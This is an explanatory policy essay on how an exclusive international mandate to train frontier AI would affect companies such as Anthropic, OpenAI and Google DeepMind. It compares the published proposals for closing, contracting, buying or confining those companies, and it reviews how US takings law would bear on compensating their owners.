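# What would happen to frontier AI companies if an international body alone could develop frontier AI

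## What is an exclusive international mandate, and whom would it affect?

An exclusive international mandate over artificial intelligence is a treaty arrangement that gives one international body the sole legal right to train AI systems above a set limit. Private companies train nearly all such systems today. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are called frontier companies because their models are at or near the highest capability of the day. Some governments also fund or direct their own programmes. The mandate would make it illegal for anyone except the body to train these systems, which is the central part of the frontier companies' work.

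*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid all other training runs above a certain size. Work on AI for narrow tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, would continue elsewhere. The paper sets aside whether states would agree to this and what laws a ban would need.

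### What the limit measures

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that a program uses to turn an input into an output. The weights start out close to random. During training, computers feed the model huge quantities of text, compare its output with the text that actually came next, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat these steps for weeks or months in a single training run, which produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model.

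The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six, because each token requires about two operations per weight to process and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would reserve that run for the international body. A model with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the text would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP and stay lawful.

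*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for counting operations, even though people worry about what a model can do. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to restrict. Chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that computation is still only a stand-in for capability, and they propose lowering the threshold as better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a developer gets from a given number of operations. A company would therefore have to plan around a limit that is more likely to fall than to rise.

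Sastry and colleagues also distinguish developing a model from deploying it, which is when the developer runs many copies of the finished model for users. The threshold applies to development. The effect on the companies would depend largely on how well a treaty could separate the two.

### Inspectors, joint laboratories and halts

Some proposals for international AI bodies would restrict companies much less than an exclusive mandate. One is an inspectorate, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The inspectorate's staff would visit data centres or test finished models, and companies would go on training under its rules. An exclusive mandate also needs inspectors (Hausenloy and colleagues want the member states to verify one another's compliance), but they would look for any large training run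 by a company, because the run itself would be a violation.

A joint project would restrict companies even less. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the uses governments could make of their computing power. States would pool money and chips to build systems together, much as European states built the particle physics laboratory CERN. Companies would face a new competitor, which might hire some of their researchers, but they could still legally train their own systems. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for keeping a technology in one place, but it seems a poor one for AI. CERN has the largest collider because nobody else has paid for a bigger one, whereas AI companies can pay for their own development, so exclusivity in AI would require a prohibition. Anthropic alone held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according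 to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe two other arrangements that are at least as drastic as an exclusive mandate but would treat the companies differently. In a Halt, which they favour, nobody develops or deploys frontier systems until researchers can justify confidence that resuming is safe. In a US National Project, the American government races to build such systems and to gain control over AI development worldwide. A halt would be harsher on the companies in one respect, because it creates no successor that might buy their assets or employ their staff. A national project would at least let American firms bargain with a single government, under law they already know.

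### One company on the first day

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the easiest example for tracing what happens on the day a mandate takes effect, because US law required it to publish its commitments before its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Suppose the treaty comes into force in 2027 and the United States has signed it.

Anthropic's next large model would be illegal from the day the mandate took effect. Governments could enforce the ban without starting at Anthropic itself. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that they order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above the limit, and note that the providers already track the size of the jobs on their machines. Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for its computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so an order to those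 firms would affect it immediately. A run already under way is a harder case. The limit applies to the total number of operations in a run, so a run that had already reached it would have to stop. Anthropic would be left with partly trained weights, and the treaty would need to state whether it could keep them.

Under the narrow definition, Claude would stay on sale because its main training has already ended. But Hausenloy and colleagues also call for the "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else", and a government could read that as covering weights that already exist. Companies also fine-tune models after the main run and train them further on human feedback, which Sastry and colleagues count as part of development. If the treaty added the computing operations used in this later training to the original total, every update to a model above the limit would be a forbidden run, and Claude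 would slowly go out of date. If it counted each update separately, Anthropic could keep improving its existing models in small steps, perhaps for years, and the limit would be much less restrictive than it appears.

Most research would continue, because experiments on small models and studies of how existing models work internally fall below the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect outside researchers to continue this kind of safety research, in some versions of the proposal with computing power lent by the consortium. Research into cheaper training methods would also be lawful, but each success would bring the abilities of forbidden systems closer to the permitted range and give the body a reason to lower the limit.

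A treaty would not automatically end Anthropic's contracts for computing. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments at about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. A year at that pace would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due, even before salaries. Its cash would get it through that year, but later years would be a problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the terms of two of the larger deals: at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company, over terms that run into 2029. NDTV Profit notes that the company's income rises and falls with use, while many of its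 infrastructure costs are fixed.

How bad this would be depends on how much capacity Anthropic could switch from training to serving customers, since much the same machines can do both. Demand for models that no longer improve might hold up well, because nobody else could sell better ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi took the core of the company's business plan to be AI that helps to build better AI, along with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. An exclusive mandate would stop the rivals too, so Anthropic would fall behind only the international body, but its shareholders would have paid for growth that the law no longer allowed.

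### The companies and their owners

Anthropic and OpenAI are independent public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, own 14.7% and 13.7% of the company, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* describes both stakes as non-voting. So a small group could agree to hand the company over, even though most of the money at risk belongs to others.

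A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI Group PBC, under a structure in place since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation would be among the losers from an exclusive mandate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of its interest in the company at the end of 2025. Microsoft received a 27% stake in the same reorganisation and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. Later funding has probably diluted that stake, but anyone who took over OpenAI's models would still have to deal with Microsoft's rights in them. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to invest another $110 billion between them, according to OpenAI's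 *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives 2027 as the expected listing date. It also reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. A treaty that interfered with existing products would therefore affect a very large number of people.

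Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's AI group is likewise part of the firm that runs Facebook and Instagram. The startup xAI has also become part of a larger company through its merger with SpaceX, which Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions. A buyer can acquire an independent firm whole, with its contracts, debts and employees, by buying its shares, but a division has no shares of its own. Its researchers work for the parent, its models run inside the parent's search engine or social networks, and its computers may do other jobs for the rest of the business. Before an international body could absorb Google DeepMind, somebody would have to separate it from Alphabet and decide which chips, patents and people went with it.

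The mandate would also affect the large technology firms in several ways. Google trains its own frontier models, owns part of Anthropic and rents computers to it. SpaceX would lose the right to train large models, and its biggest tenants might need less space.

Outside the United States, too, some AI developers are independent companies and others are divisions of larger firms. In China, DeepSeek is independent, while the Qwen models come from a part of the e-commerce group Alibaba. Nairametrics reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known independent developer in Europe. A treaty would bind these companies only if their governments signed it. Hausenloy and colleagues would try to limit the damage from countries that didn't join by denying them advanced chips, and they name the United States and China as states that could lead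 the project.

Governments also have interests to protect. Some run AI programmes directly. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi, for instance, trains the Falcon models. States publish little about their military work, so it is harder to list. Other governments have invested in the American companies. MGX, an investment firm backed by the Abu Dhabi government, took part in OpenAI's funding round of November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, and Nairametrics reports that the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI. A government with such investments would be voting on a mandate that affects their value.

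### What a treaty would have to settle

An exclusive mandate would have to settle what happens to owners' capital, company assets, staff, current products and state programmes, and different people have a claim to each. The capital now includes the savings of ordinary shareholders as well as the stakes of technology firms and foreign states. The companies' assets are partly physical and partly intellectual, and the two kinds often have different owners. Anthropic holds the weights of Claude, for example, but much of the hardware that runs it belongs to Anthropic's suppliers. A treaty could offer the staff jobs, but it could not transfer them as it could the chips. Current products matter most to customers, who have built their own work around them but would not take part in the negotiations. State programmes differ from the rest because the governments that run them would also have to sign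 the treaty.

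## What would the existing proposals do with the companies?

The published proposals answer few of these questions. They are designs for an institution, and most treat the companies mainly as the source of the danger or as a pool of skilled people. Each design still implies something about the companies' future, and the possibilities fall into four groups. A treaty could end the companies' frontier work and leave the international body to recruit their staff individually. The body could hire the companies as contractors. It could merge with them or buy them. Or the treaty could restrict them to work below the threshold and otherwise leave them alone.

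A joint project without a monopoly doesn't need any of this. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their computers, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. It suggests that some firms might license data to the project.

### Close and recruit

The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would offer leading researchers money, reputation and access to machines that nobody else could use. It would weigh each candidate's expertise, conflicts of interest, security record and nationality. Members of a team that had worked together at Anthropic for years would therefore apply individually. The consortium might reject some of them because it wanted a wider spread of countries, or because they still owned Anthropic shares, which would presumably count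 as a conflict of interest.

The paper has no plan for the companies' assets or shareholders. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to produce scientific breakthroughs at first, which all member states would share. If it later built general systems that were safe enough to use, member states would deploy them and divide the gains fairly among themselves. Any benefit to OpenAI's shareholders would come to them as citizens of member states.

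Although the plan deals only with individual researchers, the consortium would probably need some agreement with their employers to start work. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to begin by experimenting with the largest current models (they had GPT-4 in mind) and looking for versions that are safer and easier to understand. The companies own the weights of those models. The consortium could buy a copy or a licence, or governments could order the companies to supply one. It could also train an equivalent model itself, but that would take time and people who already knew how to do it.

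Hausenloy and colleagues also allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, instead of a single site, because one centre might be slow and short of ideas. A government that wanted to keep working teams together could use this provision to turn parts of the existing companies into laboratories of the consortium. That would be closer to a merger than a closure, and it would raise the question of payment, which the paper does not address.

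The order of events could hurt the companies as much as the ban itself. Hausenloy and colleagues think the United States and a few other countries might impose national moratoria first and build the treaty on them later. The companies would then lose the right to train before there was an international body to hire their staff or buy their assets. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has a similar sequence. In its opening phase, countries pass laws and set up institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. International institutions follow in the next phase, and the science needed for powerful AI under human control comes last. The executive summary includes no terms for the companies' owners. The companies would still have to pay salaries and computing bills, and they might lose many of their best people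 before the international body could make them an offer.

ControlAI's plan would also restrict some work that a limit on computation would not. One of its conditions forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. When a reader on the forum LessWrong called this too onerous, the plan's writers replied that it applied only to systems found by mathematical optimisation, not to code that people write. Another reader pointed out that optimisation produces nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. If that is right, a company could stay well below the computation limit and still break the rule by letting its model help to develop the next one. The rule could matter more than the limit to Anthropic, whose business plan relies on AI that helps to build better AI.

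Compensation comes up only in the comments on the plan. One proposes that the regulator should control the switch for shutting down a dangerous model, and that companies could sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. This would compensate companies for a mistaken shutdown, but not for the far larger loss from a ban that worked as intended.

### Hire the companies as contractors

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most explicit terms for companies, although the research group describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the early international communications satellites.

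The body would own the project and pay one or more companies to develop the AI. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. It wants the members to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to stay ahead of any competitor and partly to attract companies. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and admits that governments might find even that sum politically difficult.

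Companies could also invest in the body. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the training limit and do not attack members. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to later members, including companies. A company that bought 5% would receive 5% of the profits but would have no vote and no seat on the board of governors. Forethought includes companies to raise more capital and make the plan easier for the private sector to accept.

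It is less clear which companies could buy equity. The main proposal lets any company join if it buys equity and accepts the rules, while the draft treaty in the appendix invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members. Anthropic, worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, would meet that threshold, but Mistral would not. However, another part of the draft lets companies and individuals buy equity and doesn't mention size.

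The members would choose the contractor by a two-thirds vote, with votes in proportion to equity. Nobody could win the contract against American wishes, since all the other shareholders together hold 48%. The United States might even be able to choose alone. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the American 52% would become 52 out of 77, or 67.5% of the remaining votes, just over two-thirds. Forethought's main proposal guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The voting clause in the draft treaty omits that condition, so whether the United States could choose alone would also depend on which version the governments signed.

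The body would own the intellectual property a winning company produced, including the models. If the technology allowed it, the members would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The company would earn a fee, for which Forethought gives no formula, and a share of profits if it had bought equity. The members could later pass intellectual property and the right to sell products to a company, but that too would take a two-thirds vote, so a bidder could hardly count on it. The treaty is also interim, and new terms would have to replace it within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

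The fate of companies that lost the bidding would depend on how strictly the members limited other training, and Forethought describes the limit in three ways. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. In a fuller version, they stop training frontier models for AI research and development. The draft treaty would allow training above the threshold (initially 10²⁷ FLOP) if the body approved it and inspectors could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This last version is much less restrictive for the companies. A firm could apply to train a large model for medicine, for example, and the body would be closer to a licensing authority than to a sole developer.

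Forethought's list of decisions that need a two-thirds majority does not include approving outside runs, so a simple majority would apparently be enough, and the United States would have one by itself. American companies and Mistral, whose own government is not among the founders, would all in effect be applying to the US government. The body would also be judging applications from firms whose models might compete with its own.

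The draft does not cover the models that companies already have, or the methods a contractor would bring to the project. It gives the body ownership of work done for the project, but the contractor's earlier training methods, contained in its code and its staff's knowledge, would remain its property unless the contract transferred them. Keeping those methods would give the company more bargaining power at every renewal. That power would grow over time, because the law would prevent its former rivals from gaining recent experience of frontier training.

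Defence procurement has the same problem. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models an AI project on the F-35 fighter programme, which has Lockheed Martin as lead contractor and subcontractors from several allied countries. He adds that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget. Hiring two or three AI companies would preserve some choice, but it would give more people access to the most sensitive work, and the companies might start racing each other inside the project.

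### Merge with the companies or buy them

Belfield's own plan is a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, including chipmakers, that would end in something like a merger. The partnership could eventually carry out every frontier training run in the allied countries. It falls short of a worldwide mandate because it would leave out China and rely on chip export controls to keep Chinese developers behind.

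The plan has five phases. First, governments and companies would agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance. Second, they would use the chips to build a computing cluster and train one frontier model. Third, if that went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale with each new generation of chips. Fourth, the partnership would "fold in" the remaining private and national projects. Fifth, it would negotiate monitoring arrangements with adversaries.

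Belfield writes that the fourth phase "would not be 'banning' private developers" from frontier training. The partnership would instead get the most advanced chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them for a fixed period. When it moved to the next generation, it would sell or transfer the older chips to licensed companies and agencies. A company outside the partnership could train any model it wanted on the chips it could get.

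The result could be much the same as a ban. Suppose each new chip does three times the work of the one before, and the partnership trains a model in three months on a million new chips. An outside company with a million older chips would need nine months for the same run, and by then the partnership could have finished two more. To keep up, the company would have to find three million older chips and the electricity to run them, and its costs would be far higher than the partnership's. If it fell another generation behind, the gap would become ninefold. Few investors would fund that, so most companies would probably join the partnership or settle for smaller models.

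Still, this would work more slowly than a ban and leave more gaps. The companies could go on using the very large numbers of chips they already have. Google designs its own chips, so an order to Nvidia would not stop it, and the allocation would have to bind the manufacturers that make chips for both firms. Chipmakers would not willingly give up all their other customers, so the partnership would have to outbid those customers or governments would have to forbid the sales, which would be close to forbidding the use of the chips. A company's legal position might still be quite different from its position under a ban, because nobody would have prohibited its business.

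Belfield argues against outright nationalisation. Paying market value for the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would meet strong legal and political opposition. The American government also has little recent experience of running such enterprises. He points out that much of the pay at AI companies is in shares, and that technology firms make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, so cutting them off from the profits of AI could damage the whole stock market. He therefore wants the companies to make money inside the partnership.

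Belfield does not explain what being "fully integrated" would mean for a company's shares. The owners might exchange them for a stake in the partnership, or keep the company and put only its frontier work into a joint venture. Either way, the company would have limited influence. Belfield expects the American government to make the main decisions after informing or consulting the other partners, who could complain or withdraw. A company could credibly threaten to withdraw during the pilot, but by the fourth phase withdrawing would mean giving up the newest chips, which it could hardly do without.

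His argument also relies on cost. In 2024 he expected the cost of a single computing cluster to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought even the largest firms would then be risking their survival to build one, and might welcome partners. Anthropic's computing commitments alone are already on that scale, but investors have been more willing to fund AI than his argument assumed. A company that can raise such sums privately has less reason to give up control in return for public money. That could change quickly if investors lost confidence, because the company would still owe the payments it had committed to.

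Paying the companies' owners in shares of the international body would avoid the need for cash. One reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD, the plan's international laboratory, could win over the industry by selling stock and access to its models, much as companies do now. Absorbing whole companies this way would be hard under Forethought's equity split. OpenAI was recently worth $1.25 trillion, and it and Anthropic together are worth about $3.25 trillion. For the 23% that Forethought sets aside for sale to match that value, the whole body would have to be worth about $14 trillion. The American share would then be worth more than $7 trillion, and Forethought expects the founding members to pay for their equity. The members would have to offer the companies much more of the body or persuade them to accept much less than their market value. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open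 global investment model, people and governments around the world would instead buy shares in the companies.

The body could also take control of the computers and leave the companies in existence. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* describes an organisation that would concentrate most frontier computing in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. A company might become a tenant with its own staff and methods, although the body could cut off its access to the computers. The proposal would also prevent anyone from training or running systems above an agreed level of capability outside the monitored facilities. If an existing model was above that level, its owner could sell it only from inside the facilities.

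### Confine the companies below the threshold

Every exclusive mandate confines the companies to some extent, and for some companies that might be the only effect. A treaty could also confine them without creating a sole developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. This would remove the doubt that the consortium proposal leaves about the companies' existing products.

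Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), each state would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to work towards it. The promise binds governments, so it would apply to companies through national law. Two companies doing the same work in different countries might therefore face different penalties and perhaps have different rights to compensation. The agreement also mentions sanctions and restrictions on assets as ways for states to stop others from developing superintelligence.

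Andrea Miotti helped write the 2023 proposal for the consortium, but by June 2026 he was advocating a prohibition. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A prohibition would allow governments to set up a joint laboratory later but would not require them to. The companies would keep their staff, existing models and customers but, as under a halt, would have no prospective buyer.

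In proposals that include an international body, what happens to the confined companies depends largely on whether the body would supply them with its own models. Belfield describes two ways it could do so. The partnership could run each model centrally and sell access over the internet, or it could send the weights, under tight security, to licensed companies and public agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model to particular uses and sell access themselves. He compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium for many power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into them.

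A licensed company could thus offer its customers better products every year without training a frontier model. It would earn a distributor's margin and, because its competitors would sell versions of the same model, would have to compete on price, service or specialised uses. Google and Microsoft already have the customers and data centres for that business. Anthropic, whose main attraction is the quality of its own models, would find it harder. Even this business is doubtful under the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, who expect member states to deploy the consortium's general systems and do not mention companies as distributors.

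### Combining the routes

The table gives the likeliest outcome of each route. Where the proposals have no terms, it follows from how the route would work.

| Route | Owners | Staff | Weights | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and recruit | Keep shares in a company without its frontier work; no payment planned | Apply to the body as individuals | Stay with the company unless the body buys them or governments order a transfer | Existing products may continue; member states deploy new systems |
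| Hire as contractor | Keep the company; earn fees, plus profits on any equity they buy | Stay with their employer and work on the body's project | The company keeps its old weights; the body owns the new ones | The company sells existing products, and new ones only if the body grants the rights |
| Merge or buy | Receive cash or a stake in the body | Transfer with the company, unless they resign | Pass to the body | The body sells them or licenses others to do so |
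| Confine | Keep the company, with less room to grow | Stay, though some may leave for frontier work | Stay with the company if the treaty protects existing models | Continue, perhaps with models licensed from the body |

Some of these routes are easy to combine. Forethought's proposal combines two, since the companies that win contracts would do frontier work and the others would need approval to train above the threshold. Belfield's plan moves from contracts towards a merger as the partnership grows. A body that recruited individuals could also buy the weights of existing models, which would give the consortium a starting point and the owners at least some payment.

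If the body recruited individuals while also hiring their employer as a contractor, it would be competing with the contractor for staff, and each person it recruited would make the contractor less able to do the work. It could avoid this by dividing the jobs, with the contractor training models and the body employing the people who test and guard them. If the body bought one company and hired its rival, the rival would have to share its methods with the owner of its main competitor, and it would probably hold back whatever it could.

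The best route may also vary by company. A purchase would suit an independent firm such as Anthropic or Mistral, while a contract would probably be better for Google DeepMind and the AI divisions of Meta and SpaceX. But treating companies differently would lead to complaints, because shareholders who received cash would be safe if the project failed, while a contractor's owners would still depend on fees from the project.

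Governments might also sign a treaty without deciding any of this. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a general agreement with separate protocols for specific challenges. Negotiators could leave the terms for companies to one of those protocols, which would make the first agreement easier to reach. Until they finished that protocol, the companies, their lenders and prospective employees would not know whether to expect a sale, a contract or a smaller business.

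## Could governments close or seize the companies, and would they have to pay?

If the treaty did not set the terms for closing or seizing the companies, each country's own law would apply. An international body has no police and usually no courts that could order a company to hand anything over. The body could enter Anthropic's offices or copy the company's weights only if a member state used its own powers to allow it. Such bodies are also usually immune from lawsuits, so owners would have to seek compensation from a state. For most frontier companies, that state would be the United States.

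### What an American government could do

Signing a treaty would not by itself make frontier training a crime in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that judges cannot enforce a treaty as domestic law unless Congress passes a statute implementing it or the treaty's own terms give it that effect. Congress would have to act anyway to create criminal penalties and spend money, so the most likely course is a statute that bans training runs above the threshold and has an agency enforce the ban. Neither the treaty nor the statute could remove the owners' constitutional right to compensation. The lead opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) rejected the idea that the government can escape the Constitution by making an agreement with another country.

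A president might try to seize the companies before getting approval from Congress. Harry Truman did this with most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, a few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin. He ordered his secretary of commerce to take possession of the mills, and the secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running them as managers for the government. The companies sued. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to seize property, and that Truman had neither. Being commander in chief during a war did not give him that authority. But Black accepted that Congress "can authorize the taking of private property for public use", so the ruling would not protect AI companies from a seizure that Congress had approved.

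Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies didn't need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. The Court was not convinced, since earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure. The companies got their mills back just under eight weeks after losing them. An injunction would help an AI company less, because officials can copy a set of weights in hours and a court can't undo what engineers have learned from them, so the company would need to reach a judge before the copying started.

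The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents some power over private firms in the name of national defence. It had a seizure clause in 1952, but Truman's lawyers called it too cumbersome for the emergency, and Congress let it lapse the following year. The remaining powers mostly concern contracts and supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how a president might use them to bring about a ban without passing one. The government would require companies to accept contracts for its own AI project and would control the distribution of whatever that project needed, including computing power. If it claimed enough computing power, it could prevent anyone else from carrying out a frontier training run without any company changing owners.

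Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act allows this, but adds that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. For an international project, the government would also have to argue that computers for a body with foreign members served American defence. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. A president could perhaps use the Act to hold the companies back for a few months while Congress debated a proper statute, but the Act would be a poor basis for a permanent mandate.

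### Forbidding a use and taking the property

Congress could almost certainly ban frontier training. Whether it would have to pay the companies depends on the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. American courts have long treated seizing property differently from forbidding one use of it, even when the owner loses about as much either way.

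Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. Kansas voters then banned making or selling alcoholic drink except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and the law took effect in May 1881. Mugler kept brewing, and a state court fined him. Both sides in his case agreed that the brewery was worth at most $2,500 for any other use. Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v. Walruff* describes how a federal judge ruled for another Kansas brewer, holding that a state could not prohibit a lawful business without compensation. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). The justices held that a state that forbids a harmful use does not appropriate the property for the public's benefit, and owes the owner nothing even if the property's main value lay in that use.

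A case from the Second World War more closely resembles an AI ban. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, ordered all but the smallest gold mines to stop work within 60 days. It had already put them last in line for equipment, and by March of that year they were relying on what they had. (Hastings-Woodhouse's route to a ban on AI training would begin the same way.) The Board wanted to save machinery for mining copper and other war metals, and it hoped the miners would move to those mines, but few did. The owners sued over the lost right to mine, and the government estimated that it might owe them $30 million to $60 million.

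In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines that the War Production Board had ordered closed during World War II. The government had not occupied or used the mines, and it had left the machinery with the owners. The restriction was also temporary, and the Board had good reasons for it. But in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Court had made the government pay for losses at a coal mine that it took over during the same war to prevent a strike. The difference was that officials had formally run the coal mine.

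Judges decide the less obvious cases by weighing three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978): the rule's economic impact on the owner, how far it upset the expectations on which the owner had invested, and the character of the government's action. A taking is easier to prove when the government physically invades the property than when a general programme spreads benefits and burdens around. In that case, New York's preservation commission had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 50-storey office building on top of it, because the terminal was a landmark. The majority found no taking. The owner could still run the terminal and could transfer its unused building rights to nearby plots. Environmental Law Reporter's *Historic Preservation and the Takings Issue* (2011) describes the Court as favouring such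 transfers as a way to reduce the owner's loss.

The closest precedent for an exclusive mandate is a plant that the government stopped for the sake of international agreement. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building it at Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1971 to recover uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Officials had encouraged private firms to enter the business. The company had a construction permit but needed another licence to operate. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reprocessing plant, and in April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely. That December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most proceedings on such licences. Allied-General claimed $500 million in compensation.

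In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, the U.S. Claims Court accepted that the government had given up reprocessing nuclear fuel at home as a "bargaining chip" to win agreement on non-proliferation, but it still rejected the company's claim for compensation. The judge compared the company to food manufacturers that build a business on an artificial sweetener and bear the loss if it turns out to cause cancer.

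The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, agreed in 1988. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988), which defended the ruling, gives two independent grounds for it. The first is that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and the president regarded reprocessing at Barnwell as a threat to national defence. The second is that the company had built its plant under a statute that required a licence to operate and required the Commission to consider national security before granting one. The judges added that official encouragement was not a promise. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

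The company's suppliers had no right to compensation either. NL Industries had built a costly fleet of vehicles to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the decision made the fleet useless. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that a firm has no takings claim when the government's action makes it lose a customer. Amazon and SpaceX would be in much the same position if a ban left Anthropic unable to pay for its computing.

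The safety argument is somewhat weaker today than it was in 1988, at least for land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economic value from land is a taking, even if lawmakers call the forbidden use harmful, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. The Court also remarked that owners of commercial goods should expect new rules to sometimes make those goods worthless, which would help the government in a dispute about chips or software.

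### Would a ban on frontier training count as a taking?

A ban would leave Anthropic with its chips, existing models and customers, but much of its market value comes from profits investors expect from models it has not trained yet. The Supreme Court gave little weight to lost profits in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), when it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that traders had acquired lawfully. Even if an AI ban cut Anthropic's value by three-quarters, the loss would be no greater in proportion than Mugler's. Alphabet would find it even harder to prove a severe economic impact, because judges usually consider the affected property as a whole and Alphabet has many other businesses. Independent companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have better claims, and one of them might be the first to test the law.

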